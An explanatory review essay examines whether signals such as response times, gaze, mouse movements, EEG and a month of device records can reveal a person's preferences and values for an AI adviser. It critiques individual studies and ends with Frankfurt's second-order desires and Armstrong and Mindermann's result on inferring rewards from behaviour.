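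This has the same form as the choice formula above, with the difference in scores in place of 2av. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) points out that the drift-diffusion model reduces to Bradley–Terry if one ignores response times. Developers could therefore add response times to the methods they already use.

The 2024 paper did this for a system that has limited time to find a person's favourite option. In simulations based on three real datasets, the system made fewer mistakes when it used response times as well as choices. Response times added little where preferences were weak, but they did no harm. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) extends the idea to neural-network reward models. Its training method prevents small errors in the estimated response times from biasing what the model learns about preferences. *ResponseRank* (2025) also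 treats a fast answer as a sign of a strong preference, and cites evidence that a model that learns the strength of preferences predicts new choices better.

Two papers from 2026 use response times to account for differences between people. If a group's choices split evenly between two answers, everyone may be indifferent, or half the group may strongly prefer one answer and half the other. The choices look the same in both cases, but by the figures in the table, the indifferent people would take about twice as long. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* therefore gives each person a separate drift. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* considers a model that has to adapt to an unfamiliar kind of person from a few examples, which is similar to advising a new user. It argues that choices alone are not always enough for this, but that choices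 combined with response times are enough.

That argument relies on groups of people with identical preferences who decide exactly as the drift-diffusion model describes. The model has a long record of fitting quick decisions in the laboratory, but that is a weaker reason to trust it for decisions that people consider overnight, discuss with family and revise.

### What people look at before they choose

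Krajbich, Armel and Rangel added gaze to the drift-diffusion model in 2010. In their attentional version, a person discounts the option that she isn't looking at. While she looks at the left option, the average drift towards it is proportional to

(value of left) − θ × (value of right)

and while she looks at the right option, the discount θ, a number between 0 and 1, applies to the left one instead. Suppose the guest would rate the meat 5 and the rice 4, and θ is 0.5. While she looks at the meat, the evidence moves towards it at a rate of 5 − 2 = 3. While she looks at the rice, it moves towards the rice at 4 − 2.5 = 1.5. If she spends more than two thirds of her time looking at the rice, the total will tend to drift towards the rice, although she likes the meat more.

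*An uncertainty-based model of the effects of fixation on choice* describes a test of the model in which participants rated 70 snacks from −10 to 10, then chose between pairs of them while a camera tracked their eyes. They tended to choose the snack they had looked at for longer, even when they had rated both the same. They also chose faster when the ratings were further apart, as the original drift-diffusion model predicts. *Proactive Information Sampling in Value-Based Decision-Making* reanalyses the data and reports that people were more likely to choose the snack they looked at last. It estimates that the last look shifted the odds about as much as one extra rating point.

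This link between gaze and choice has at least two explanations. Looking at a snack may help form the preference, according to the attentional model. Or a person may decide first, then look at the chosen snack before pressing the key. Zylberberg and colleagues tested two predictions of the attentional model on existing data from the snack task.

First, if attention multiplies value, gaze should matter more when a person likes both snacks a lot. With θ at 0.5, looking at one of two snacks moves the evidence at a rate of 1 if both are rated 2, and at a rate of 4 if both are rated 8. The last look should therefore predict the choice better when both ratings are high. In four datasets, Zylberberg and colleagues found either no such pattern or the reverse.

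The second concerns people who pick the snack they had rated lower. The model predicts that they look at the chosen snack for longer than people do when their choice agrees with their ratings, because the extra looking time has to make up for the snack's lower value. Zylberberg and colleagues found no significant difference in looking time between the two kinds of choice in any dataset.

They then built a rival model in which gaze has no effect on the decision and moves to the chosen snack afterwards. It reproduced several findings, including the tendency to choose the last item looked at, but didn't fully account for the link between total looking time and choice. They conclude that gaze probably reflects both the process of deciding and what happens after it. Experiments in which researchers shifted people's choices by steering their attention also suggest that gaze doesn't only follow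 the decision.

A long look can also be a sign of doubt. In *Fixation patterns in simple choice reflect optimal information sampling*, Callaway, Rangel and Griffiths (2021) worked out that a person who wants to choose well without spending too long should look at options that seem good but whose value is still uncertain. If the guest keeps glancing at an unfamiliar stew, she may want it or may be trying to figure out what is in it.

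### Mouse movements and gaze as feedback on a chatbot

Developers would like to use these signals because explicit feedback is scarce. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that only 1% to 3% of users click buttons such as thumbs-up. Chang's group built a website where workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, chose topics they wanted to learn about and asked language models questions. In about half of the tasks, the workers saw two answers side by side and marked the one they preferred. The site recorded the position of the mouse and, through the worker's webcam, an estimate of gaze about ten times a second.

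The dataset covers 59 workers. Models given only the question and the two answers predicted the workers' preferences with about 55% accuracy. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reached 64% when it also used data such as how long a worker spent on each answer and how far down they read. On 695 comparisons, that is about 60 more correct predictions.

The 64% is probably too high because Chang and colleagues also used the test data to select the features. They first trained a random forest on all the data and kept the 50 features that most influenced its predictions. They then ran a five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other four. Without the feature selection, accuracy was 60.7%. Some of the difference may be a real benefit from dropping useless features, but 60.7% is the safer figure.

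It is also unclear how well the method would work for a new user, because the description of the cross-validation doesn't mention keeping each worker's comparisons together in one part. Since 27 people completed 80% of the tasks, the model was probably often tested on people whose other comparisons were in its training data. Labels that identified the five most active workers did not improve its predictions, which is weak evidence that familiarity with particular workers mattered little. A personal adviser would have the advantage of earlier data from its own user, so the relevant test would be to train a model on a person's earlier weeks and predict her later ones.

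Mouse data was more useful than gaze data. Accuracy was 62.7% without the gaze data and 60.9% without the mouse data. Mouse data helped most with long answers, and Chang and colleagues think this is partly because workers had to move the pointer over an answer to scroll through it. If so, the signal depends partly on the page layout and might weaken on a screen large enough to show both answers in full.

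The signals did much worse when workers scored one answer at a time, which is how an assistant usually gives them. The model explained only about 5% of the variation in these scores, which ran from 1 to 5. Workers differed in how generously they scored and rarely varied their scores within a session, so the model had little to learn from.

Chang and colleagues also used the predicted preferences to train eight small language models, and had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini score the results from 1 to 10. Training on predictions from the text alone raised the average score by 0.12, and training on predictions from text and mouse data raised it by 0.35. Predictions from mouse and gaze together were the most accurate but raised it by only 0.19, and the workers' stated preferences raised it by 0.11. Chang and colleagues attribute the last result to the training method, which could take account of how confident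 each prediction was but had no such information for stated preferences. Whether or not they are right, the gain in quality did not come simply from knowing better what the workers preferred.

### Choices between images

*Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller but cleaner test at Columbia University. Thirty people each chose 60 times between two AI images generated from the same written prompt. They had no time limit, and a laboratory eye tracker recorded their gaze 250 times a second. After each choice, they rated their confidence. The researchers tested their models only on people who were not in the training data.

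A model using all the gaze features identified the chosen image 75% of the time. Where the person looked last was enough on its own to identify it 76% of the time. At first, people divided their gaze about equally between the images. In the final second their gaze shifted, and by the time they pressed the key they were looking at the chosen image about 80% of the time. This shift, which researchers call the gaze cascade, is a good predictor of the choice, but it happens just before the person chooses.

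Without the last look, accuracy fell to 68% (95% confidence interval 61% to 74%). Papadopoulos and colleagues take this as a sign that people look more at the chosen image throughout the trial. However, the remaining features include looking time from the final second. People looked at the chosen image for 2.30 seconds on average and at the other for 2.13, a difference of 0.17 seconds. If the share of gaze on the chosen image climbs steadily from 50% to 80% during the last second, it averages 65%, and that second alone could produce a difference of up to 0.3 seconds. People may therefore have begun to favour the chosen image later in the trial than Papadopoulos and colleagues infer. A model that used only data from the first half of each trial would help to settle this.

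The experiment also directly tested whether hesitation reveals uncertainty. The researchers tried to separate high-confidence choices from the rest, a task on which always giving the more common answer would be right 55% of the time. Predictions based on response time were right 58% of the time, and those based on how often a person looked back and forth between the images were right 66% of the time. The gap was smaller by AUROC, at 0.66 and 0.70. Slower choices tended to be less confident, as expected from the drift-diffusion model, but response time only weakly predicted confidence in a single choice.

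### When more reading means less liking

People looked slightly longer at the images they chose, and Chang's workers tended to spend longer on the answers they liked. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite when they tracked the eye movements of 24 people reading pairs of chatbot answers, one after the other. Readers spent slightly more time per word on the answers they rejected than on those they preferred (a difference of about a fifth of a standard deviation).

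The results may be compatible. The preferred answers were longer, so a reader could spend more time on them in total but less on each word. Badly written answers may also take more effort to read. An adviser that treated long looks as approval would then sometimes mistake the less preferred answer for the preferred one, depending on whether it measured time per answer or per word.

Lopez-Cardona and colleagues decided which answer was preferred using the labels of the people who had annotated the original collection of answers, rather than the choices of the readers in their own study. Their result therefore concerns how people read answers that others had preferred, which is useful for training a general chatbot but less informative about a reader's own taste.

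The same limit applies more strongly to synthetic gaze. An assistant normally has no eye tracker, so some developers use a model that predicts from the text how long people will look at each word. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025) reviews this work and presents such models as a way to address the shortage of eye-tracking recordings. Synthetic gaze may well improve a language model, but it depends only on the text. If two users with opposite tastes read the same answer, the predicted gaze is identical for both, so the assistant can't learn from it what either prefers.

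### Preferences from brain activity

Economists usually infer preferences from choices, so they have little evidence about what people prefer when those people have never faced the choice in question. In *Neural Activity Reveals Preferences Without Choices* (2014), Smith, Bernheim, Camerer and Rangel tested whether they could infer what people would choose from brain responses recorded while those people were not choosing anything. They fitted models that linked brain responses to later choices, then predicted choices for new items and new groups of people. They judged the predictions accurate enough to show that the approach was feasible.

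An adviser faces the same difficulty with decisions its user has never made before. But the method still needs some initial choices to establish which brain responses go with which choices. It then extends what researchers know about familiar options to new ones of a similar kind. A model trained on snack choices would not obviously help with decisions about a dying parent's care.

A later experiment used fMRI to scan people as they decided whether to fund projects on a crowdfunding site. *When Brain Beats Behavior* reports more activity in the nucleus accumbens, a deep region that neuroscientists associate with expected reward, when people saw projects that they went on to fund. The difference appeared early in the presentation, before they could press a button. Activity in part of the frontal cortex also differed, but later. The method requires the user to be in a scanner. The associations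 are statistically significant, but they describe an average and don't measure how often an adviser would correctly predict one user's next choice.

EEG is more practical, since it needs only a cap or a headband. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *EEG-Based Brain-LLM Interface for Human Preference Aligned Generation*, want to help people who can't easily speak or type, such as some people with motor neurone disease. They recorded ten healthy volunteers with a 64-channel system. Each volunteer completed 130 trials, in which they read a prompt, looked at an AI-generated image for three seconds and rated it "Satisfied" or "Unsatisfied". The researchers used the two seconds of EEG that ended 0.3 seconds before the button press, to exclude the signals for moving a finger.

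Their best model classified the ratings correctly in about 81% of trials, with an AUROC of 0.88. Earlier training on a large collection of other people's EEG recordings gave it an advantage. Accuracy was highest between one and two seconds before the button press and fell as the press approached. Electrodes over the front of the head mattered most and those over the areas that control movement least. This makes it less likely that the model was detecting preparations to press one button or the other.

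However, the 81% applies only to selected trials. Each volunteer rated the image a second time straight afterwards, and Zhang and colleagues discarded any trial where the two ratings differed. Clear reactions are presumably easier to classify than mixed ones, and an adviser would have to classify both. The researchers also acknowledge that performance is still limited without calibration for each person, so a new user would first have to rate many images while wearing the cap.

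Part of the signal may also come from volunteers noticing mistakes rather than from their taste. Many of the prompts tested whether the image generator could follow instructions, for example by drawing exactly seven ice cubes and three coins. A volunteer who counts six cubes will press "Unsatisfied" whatever she thinks of the picture. Detecting this reaction would still be useful to someone who can't speak, but it reveals less about what they like.

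Zhang and colleagues then built a working system. If the EEG suggested that a user was dissatisfied, a second AI model criticised the image and rewrote the prompt, and the generator tried again, up to five times. With GPT-4o as the image generator, the share of images that users found satisfactory rose from 65% to 92%. But the researchers compared the final images only with the first attempts. Rewriting every prompt five times without EEG might also have improved the images, so we can't tell from this experiment how much the brain signals contributed.

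### Judgements made within seconds

The judgements in these experiments were quick and mostly of little consequence. The volunteers in the EEG study had three seconds with each image, and the people at Columbia took 11 seconds on average to choose between two. Chang's workers spent longer, at least a minute and a half on each topic, but they had picked the topics from a list and did not know them well. The choices in the snack experiments mattered slightly more, because hungry people chose what they would rather eat at the end of the session.

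Even these small preferences were not always stable. Some people in the snack experiments chose the item they had rated lower earlier in the same session, and some of the EEG volunteers changed their judgement of an image when they saw it again. In every case, the researchers predicted whether a person liked a response, a picture or a snack at about the moment she said so. Smart glasses that could do the same might detect that the dinner guest will take the meat perhaps a second before she reaches for it.

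## Can a person's moral views and values be predicted from device data?

Moral views and values last much longer than a preference between snacks, so evidence of them is more likely to build up over weeks of ordinary life. Phones and computers already record people's behaviour over such periods. In a large American study, models trained on these records predicted somewhat better than chance whether a person scored high or low on a particular value. They predicted the person's gender, age or ethnicity much more accurately.

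### Two questionnaires and a month of records

*Predicting Demographics, Moral Foundations, and Human Values from Digital Behaviours* (Kalimeri, Beiró and colleagues, 2017) studied 7,633 people in the United States around 2015. Participants let the researchers log a month of their activity in return for payment. The log covered desktop web browsing for 5,008 of them, and web browsing and app use on a phone for the other 2,625. It stored only the domain name of each website, so it could show that someone visited Wikipedia but not what they read there.

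The sample is not as closely representative of the US population as the researchers say. It roughly matches the population in income and region, but only 3.4% of participants were under 25, compared with 13% of American adults, and 4.5% were Hispanic, compared with about 18% of the population.

Participants also answered two questionnaires. One was the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which is based on a theory, associated with the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, that moral judgement rests on five concerns: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. Purity covers chastity, wholesomeness and control of one's desires. The questionnaire has 30 items, six for each concern.

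The Portrait Values Questionnaire measures ten basic values identified by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. Benevolence is concern for people one is close to, and universalism is concern for all people and for nature. *Cultural Value Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a version in which respondents read 40 short portraits of people and rate how much each person is like them.

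The dinner guest's vegetarianism might raise her score for universalism, and her wish not to offend her host might raise her score for conformity. Neither score would show which value she thinks should take priority at the dinner.

Kalimeri and colleagues split the participants at the median of each scale and labelled one half "high" and the other "low". They trained random forests to predict these labels from the device records and tested the models only on people outside the training data.

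### How accurate the predictions were

The table gives AUROC scores, where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect prediction. The researchers tried four sets of records (desktop browsing, phone browsing, phone apps, and the two kinds of phone data together). Each figure is the best of the four results, which slightly overstates the models' performance.

| Demographic attribute | AUROC | Moral foundation | AUROC | Basic value | AUROC |
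|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.90 | Purity | 0.67 | Universalism | 0.62 |
| Ethnicity | 0.74 | Authority | 0.66 | Hedonism | 0.60 |
| Parenthood | 0.72 | Loyalty | 0.63 | Tradition | 0.60 |
| Age | 0.71 | Care | 0.62 | Achievement | 0.59 |
| Marital status | 0.67 | Fairness | 0.58 | Conformity | 0.59 |
| Wealth | 0.66 | | | Power | 0.58 |
| Smoking | 0.64 | | | Security | 0.58 |
| Income | 0.60 | | | Stimulation | 0.58 |
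| Political party | 0.60 | | | Self-direction | 0.57 |
| Education | 0.59 | | | Benevolence | 0.56 |

Some demographic attributes look as hard to predict as values partly because the models had to choose among more categories for them, while each value had only two. Political party had four categories, and when Kalimeri and colleagues kept only Democrats and Republicans, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70. When they divided age into two groups, the AUROC for age rose from 0.71 to 0.86.

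AUROC measures how well a model ranks pairs of people, but an adviser must decide whether a single user is high or low on a value such as tradition. If scores follow a bell curve, as is usually assumed, an AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to about 57% correct decisions, compared with 50% by chance. The figure is about 62% for purity and about 82% for gender. An adviser that profiled a user on all ten values would get between five and six right on average, compared with five by chance.

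Even a correct label would be of limited use to an adviser helping a user with a hard decision. The adviser needs to know how the user weighs her own values against each other, but "high on tradition" means that she scored higher than half of the sample. She might still care less about tradition than about most of the other nine values.

### Later attempts with phones, watches and language models

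These records are more than ten years old, and people now do far more on their phones. But no later study of comparable size seems to have tried to predict values from device data. *Computational Assessment of Psychological Characteristics* suggests one reason: researchers have concentrated on the "Big Five" personality traits, such as extraversion, and left much else unexplored.

*Personality Constructs Predictions Beyond FFM/Big5* (2026) used phone data collected from 104 people over 7 to 10 days to try to predict 59 traits and types, including personal values, drawn from 16 psychological theories. It counted a prediction as successful if it correlated with the questionnaire score at 0.34 or more. Predictions met this threshold for four theories (adult attachment, the Big Five, distress tolerance and creativity), but not for the theories of personal values. With so few people and so many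 traits, the study could easily have missed a weak link, but it provides no evidence that newer phones have made values predictable.

Studies that report stronger results are even smaller. *Heart Beats Brain* reports that, among 26 people, seven features of e-mail behaviour, such as how quickly they responded, explained 70% of the variation in their moral foundations scores. With so few people, a regression on seven predictors explains about 28% of the variation on average (7 divided by 25) even if the predictors are random numbers, and more if researchers select the predictors that work best. A larger check on 655 employees looked at the emotionality of their messages, not their moral values.

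Sun and Gloor (2020), in *Measuring Moral Values with Smartwatch-Based Body Sensors*, compared people's values with the heart rate, movement and background noise recorded by their smartwatches. People with a faster average heart rate tended to score higher on conservation (tradition, conformity and security together) and lower on openness to change. The 7,679 records came from only 30 people, who were students or staff in research. The regression describes associations within this group and does not test predictions for anyone new. Women in the sample also scored as more conservative than men, and women's hearts beat slightly faster on average. A sample of 30 is too small to show whether heart rate is linked to values independently of gender, age or fitness.

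Language models can also be used to infer values from what people write. *EAVIT (2025)* proposes doing this with text that people produce anyway, but tested the idea on simulated people. GPT-4 was given a set of questionnaire answers and asked to write opinions on 20 social topics as a person with those values. The EAVIT system then tried to identify the values from the opinions. Since GPT-4 had just been given the answers, it may have expressed the values far more plainly than a real person would.

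In *AI and My Values* (2026), real participants chatted with a language model, which inferred a chart of 19 Schwartz values for each person from the conversations. The charts agreed moderately well with ones based on a standard questionnaire, though the model did badly on values that had never come up in conversation. When participants compared their two charts without knowing which was which, 75% thought the questionnaire's chart represented them better. A quarter preferred the model's chart, which is a respectable result for casual conversation, but the model was working from what people said about their lives, not from records of their behaviour.

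### Noisy answers and ambiguous behaviour

Unreliable questionnaire answers do not seem to be the main reason the predictions were weak. Kalimeri and colleagues estimated each scale's reliability by measuring how consistently people answered its items. For Schwartz's values, reliability ranged from 0.60 for tradition to 0.86 for achievement. If unreliable answers were the main problem, achievement should have been much easier to predict than tradition, but the AUROC scores were 0.59 for achievement and 0.60 for tradition.

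We can also estimate how much the noise matters. Suppose that a model's output and a questionnaire score both follow bell curves and have a correlation of r. If researchers divide the score at its median, then

AUROC = 1/2 + (2/π) × arcsin(r/√2)

An AUROC of 0.60 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.22. Correcting for random error in the answers about tradition means dividing by the square root of their reliability, √0.60, which gives 0.29, or an AUROC of 0.63. A model that perfectly predicted how much people value tradition would score about 0.87 against these noisy answers, by the same formula. Random error therefore explains only a small part of the failure. Systematic error could explain more, for example if some people flatter themselves more than others.

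A more serious difficulty is that people with different values often do the same things. Visits to the petition site change.org were among the best predictors of high scores for care and fairness. But one person may go there to oppose a factory farm and another to save a car park, and both visits appear in the log as the same domain name. People with the same value also act on it in different ways. Kalimeri and colleagues contrast fairness with extraversion, which shows fairly directly in how often someone communicates. But someone who cares about fairness may show it mainly in how she divides an inheritance or marks her students' essays.

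The results for purity fit this explanation. Purity was the most predictable moral foundation, and its best single predictor was a Bible app. Religious people often use apps to practise their religion, but no similar app exists for practising fairness.

Among the 1,210 most active desktop users in Kalimeri and colleagues' study, giving the models more than about 40 websites per person made little difference. This gives some reason to doubt their suggestion that a longer period of observation would help. More detailed records, such as the pages people read, might help more than a longer list of domain names.

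### When a value prediction is a stereotype

The models may also have inferred a person's demographic group and then predicted the values typical of that group. The paper lists the ten best predictors of each attribute, and many appear on the lists for both values and demographics. Snapchat predicted both openness to change and being aged 18 to 24. A Bible app predicted high scores for purity, conservation and conformity, and was also among the best predictors of being African American.

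An invented example shows how this can mislead. Suppose that a population has two groups of equal size. In group A, 65% of people score high on conservation and 40% use a Bible app. In group B, 35% score high and 10% use the app. Suppose also that, within each group, people who use the app are no more conservative than people who don't. Then

P(high | app) = (0.65 × 0.40 + 0.35 × 0.10) / (0.40 + 0.10) = 59%

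The app helps predict its users' values only by indicating which group they probably belong to. If a member of group B installs it to study the Bible as literature, her predicted chance of being conservative is 59%, although her actual chance is still 35%. For someone in group A without the app, the prediction is 47% instead of 65%.

In this population, a model given only each person's group would reach an AUROC of 0.65, slightly above the best score for conservation in the American study, 0.63. The group figures are invented, so this does not prove that the real models used group membership alone, but it shows that a model can score this high without any information about individuals beyond their group.

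Researchers could test for this by predicting values from demographics alone, then checking whether adding device data improved the predictions. Kalimeri and colleagues had the data for this comparison but did not report one.

Research on music offers some evidence on the other side. *More Than Words* (2022) cites an earlier survey in which people rated 13 genres of music and answered the Moral Foundations Questionnaire. Adding age, gender, education and political views to the music ratings improved predictions of moral values only marginally, and *More Than Words* concludes from this that music preferences can explain moral values on their own. But the same result would appear if people's taste in music already reflected their age and politics. *Modelling Moral Traits with Music Listening Preferences and Demographics* (2021) mentions research that predicted age, gender and nationality from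 what people listened to on the site Last.fm. A more informative test would start with the demographics and measure how much adding the music ratings improves the predictions.

Signals from the body may have the same problem. Association for Psychological Science's *Liberals and Conservatives May Feel Moral Violations Differently* describes research by Atari and colleagues on where in the body people feel moral violations. The sensations people reported differed between political groups but not between moral foundations. The research did not test whether sensors would find the same pattern. If they did, they would detect a user's politics better than which of her values someone had offended.

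Group membership is still evidence of a person's values, and a small improvement over guessing can be worth money to an advertiser who addresses a million people. A personal adviser has only one user and is supposed to help her decide by her own values. Stereotypes would mislead it most about users who have broken with their background, such as someone who has left her parents' church. Relying on stereotypes might also involve guessing a user's religion or politics, which some laws restrict.

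### What the data adds once the user has answered

An adviser can ask its user about her values. The 30 items of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire take a few minutes to answer, while the models needed a month of records and still predicted the answers poorly. So the useful question for an adviser is whether adding device data improves predictions based on what the user has already said. Psychologists call this improvement incremental validity.

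Suppose that researchers want to predict some outcome, and that testimony has a correlation of t with it, device data has a correlation of d with it, and the two sources have a correlation of o with each other. Adding the device data then increases the share of variation explained by

(d − t × o)² / (1 − o²)

If t is 0.6, an invented but plausible figure, and d is 0.22, the correlation that corresponds to an AUROC of 0.60, testimony alone explains 36% of the variation. Device data adds almost five percentage points if the two sources are uncorrelated, and less than one if their correlation is 0.22. If the correlation is about 0.37, device data adds nothing, because the testimony already contains everything useful in it.

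Kalimeri and colleagues could not have tested whether device data predicts a person's values better than a questionnaire does, because they used the questionnaire answers as the ground truth, and no other data can predict those answers better than the answers themselves. A proper test needs a separate outcome, such as the decision a person makes a year later and whether she still stands by it.

No published study seems to have tested whether device data improve on self-reports for predicting values. In Tutunji and colleagues' study of student stress, bodily signals did improve on self-reports. But stress rises and falls within hours, so a sensor can catch changes between surveys. Values change slowly, so a user's answers about them stay up to date for much longer.

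*AI and My Values* compares two kinds of testimony and uses the participants' own opinion to judge between them. Sun and Gloor started with sensor data and added the results of a personality questionnaire, which made their predictions of values significantly more accurate in early tests.

### People who cannot be asked

Some people cannot answer questions about their values, and for them a weak prediction might be better than none. Ethicists have discussed this most for patients who are unconscious or have severe dementia, whose doctors and relatives try to choose the treatment the patient would have chosen. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes that most people leave no written instructions, and that the instructions people do leave often don't cover the situation that arises. According to *Predicting patient reported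 outcome measures*, the guesses of estranged relatives, friends and court-appointed representatives are often no better than chance.

In 2014 Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a Patient Preference Predictor to help with these decisions. According to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*, they wanted to survey many people about their health, attitudes, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A statistical model would then use characteristics such as age, gender, ethnicity, education and religion to estimate what a patient would want.

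This design openly predicts from group membership. Critics object that it fails to respect the patient's autonomy, since she might have had her own reasons for wanting something that people like her usually refuse. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) responded with a personalised version, the P4, in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. It would be a language model further trained on data from the individual patient. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, a critique of the idea, describes this data as the patient's digital footprint and gives social media as an example. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to critics by the P4's defenders, compares the P4 to a "digital psychological twin" of the patient.

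A patient's old messages may contain what she said about her mother's last illness, which is much more relevant to the decision than a list of the websites she visited. Research on browsing records, which has had poor results, is therefore weak evidence for or against the P4 proposals. The proposals also don't depend on heart rate or gaze. An unconscious patient's pulse might show that she is in distress, but not whether she would accept six months of distress for a chance of going home.

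A team at the National University of Singapore has built an early version of a P4 that asks people about medical scenarios. According to NUS Medicine's *P4 (Personalised Patient Preference Predictor)*, the system uses their answers to learn how they weigh a longer life against comfort, independence and the burden on others. It then applies these priorities to new scenarios and shows which ones led to each recommendation. The prototype agreed with participants 86.7% of the time, but NUS Medicine does not say how many people took part or how well a system without personal data would have done. That comparison matters because, if 85% of people would refuse a certain treatment, a system that predicted refusal for everyone would be right 85% of the time.

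The people who use this prototype are well enough to answer questions. A personal adviser could likewise ask the dinner guest about such trade-offs every few years and keep her answers in case she can no longer give them later.

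## Why does predicting a choice not show what a person values?

Suppose that a personal adviser could predict everything its user will ever do. It would know that the dinner guest is about to take the meat, but not whether she thinks she should. Better sensors and longer records would make the predictions more accurate and still leave that question open. The argument has three premises:

1. A signal such as a widening pupil is, at best, evidence of a reaction.
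2. A person may endorse a reaction, disown it or never have thought about it.
3. The signal can look the same in all of these cases.

If the premises are true, a reaction does not by itself show what someone values. Someone defending the use of sensors would do best to challenge the third premise, because endorsing or disowning a reaction might leave its own traces in the body.

### Wanting the meat, and wanting not to act on it

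The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the second premise its best-known form in 1971, when he distinguished desires from desires about desires. Sider's teaching notes, *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, define a first-order desire as a desire to do something and a second-order desire as a desire to have a first-order desire. A second-order volition is, more specifically, a wish that a particular desire be the one that moves you to act.

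Frankfurt gives the example of three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug but wants to resist the craving. The willing addict has the same craving and is glad to act on it. The third, whom Frankfurt calls a "wanton", doesn't care which of his desires he acts on. All three may take the drug, and an observer who recorded only the craving and the dose would have the same record for each.

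Suppose the guest's pupils widen at the sight of the meat, and the cause is appetite rather than dim light. She may be struggling to keep to a vegetarian diet, may have given it up without regret, or may never have asked herself whether eating meat is a problem. The appetite is present in each case, so her pupils don't show which one is true.

Bayes' rule shows how little the adviser learns from the guest's pupils. Suppose, to use invented figures, that it starts by treating her as equally likely to disown her appetite or endorse it. If pupils widen 80% of the time in either case, the probability that she disowns it stays at 50% when hers widen. Resisting the appetite may take effort that also widens the pupils. If they widen 90% of the time in people who disown the appetite, and still 80% in people who endorse it, the probability rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.40), or 53%. A defender of sensors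 would need a signal that differs a good deal between people who endorse a desire and people who disown it, because even very accurate detection of the desire itself would not distinguish them.

A person can also have a second-order volition not to act on a desire without wishing to be rid of the desire. The guest may be happy to enjoy the smell of roast lamb as long as she doesn't eat it. If her adviser took a smaller pupil response as a sign of progress, it would be measuring whether her desire had weakened, which she isn't trying to achieve.

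Frankfurt's distinction does not fully define a considered value. A desire about a desire may itself be unreflective, as when someone is ashamed of an ordinary appetite because her parents were ashamed of it. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon points out that a desire may also be truly ours because of its role in our lives or its relation to our other desires, rather than because we freely adopted it. This idea is more promising for work with behavioural data, since months of records can show what a person keeps returning to. But an addict keeps returning to the drug, so the records would have to show more about a desire's role than how often she acts on it.

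### Several explanations for the same behaviour

Computer scientists face a similar problem in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to work out what someone wants by watching what they do. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, treat a person as a combination of two things that nobody can observe directly. One is a reward function R, which gives every action in every situation a number from −1 to 1 for how much the person wants it. The other is a planner p, the procedure that turns those wants into behaviour, including all of the person's biases and weaknesses. What an observer can see is the policy π, meaning what the person does in each situation. A planner and a reward function fit the observations if

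p(R) = π

Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy π and any reward function, some planner produces π from that reward function. They prove this in one step, by choosing the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function.

Suppose the guest eats meat when a host serves it and cooks lentils at home. The first three rows of the table are based on a construction in the paper, and the last is the explanation most of her friends would give.

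| Explanation | What she wants (R) | How she decides (p) |
|---|---|---|
| Rational | Meat at a host's table and lentils at home, each worth 1; anything else 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward |
| Anti-rational | Meat at a host's table and lentils at home, each worth −1; anything else 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward |
| Fixed habit | Nothing; every option is worth 0 | Follows a rule that ignores rewards |
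| Struggling vegetarian | To avoid meat everywhere | Takes the option with the highest reward, except that she gives way at a host's table |

The explanations all predict the same meals but call for very different advice. An adviser that acted on the first would recommend the lamb. If it acted on the second, it would try to make sure she never again got the dinner she chose, and if it acted on the last, it would help her to decline.

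The proof already assumes that the observer knows what the person would do in every situation, so more observation would not rule out any of the four rows.

When theories fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simplest one, following Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this principle fails here. They measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces them. Any explanation that fits contains enough information to work out the policy, and a few more lines of code turn the policy into any of the first three rows. Those rows are therefore about as simple as the simplest explanation that fits. Reversing the sign of both the planner and the reward function also takes very little code, so the true explanation and its opposite are almost equally simple.

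They also conjecture that the true explanation is probably more complicated than the absurd ones, because it has to specify when and how far a person falls short of her own aims. The last row begins to do this with its exception for hosts. The results assume a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any explanation short.

People find the second and third rows too strange to believe because of what they already assume about human beings. Their disbelief is consistent with the theorem, which shows that this assumption cannot come from the behaviour itself. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's claim that no conclusion about what ought to be follows from facts alone.

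### What changes when a sensor joins in

A sensor gives the adviser information about how a person came to act, which her actions may not reveal. Armstrong and Mindermann make a similar point with an example about poker. Only one pair of cards would let Bob beat Alice's hand, but he has been betting very confidently. Alice calls his bet, which she might do whether she wants to win or to lose. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob and want to flatter him by losing, and his confidence has convinced her that she will.

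If Alice were a computer program, an observer could read the code to settle what her behaviour leaves open. If the program estimates the odds of winning from the cards and calls when they are good, it is playing for the money. If it estimates them from Bob's manner and calls when they are bad, it is pursuing Bob. This method works only if the variable labelled "probability of winning" represents the probability of winning. A person's brain has no such labels, so the observer would have to find out what each internal state represents.

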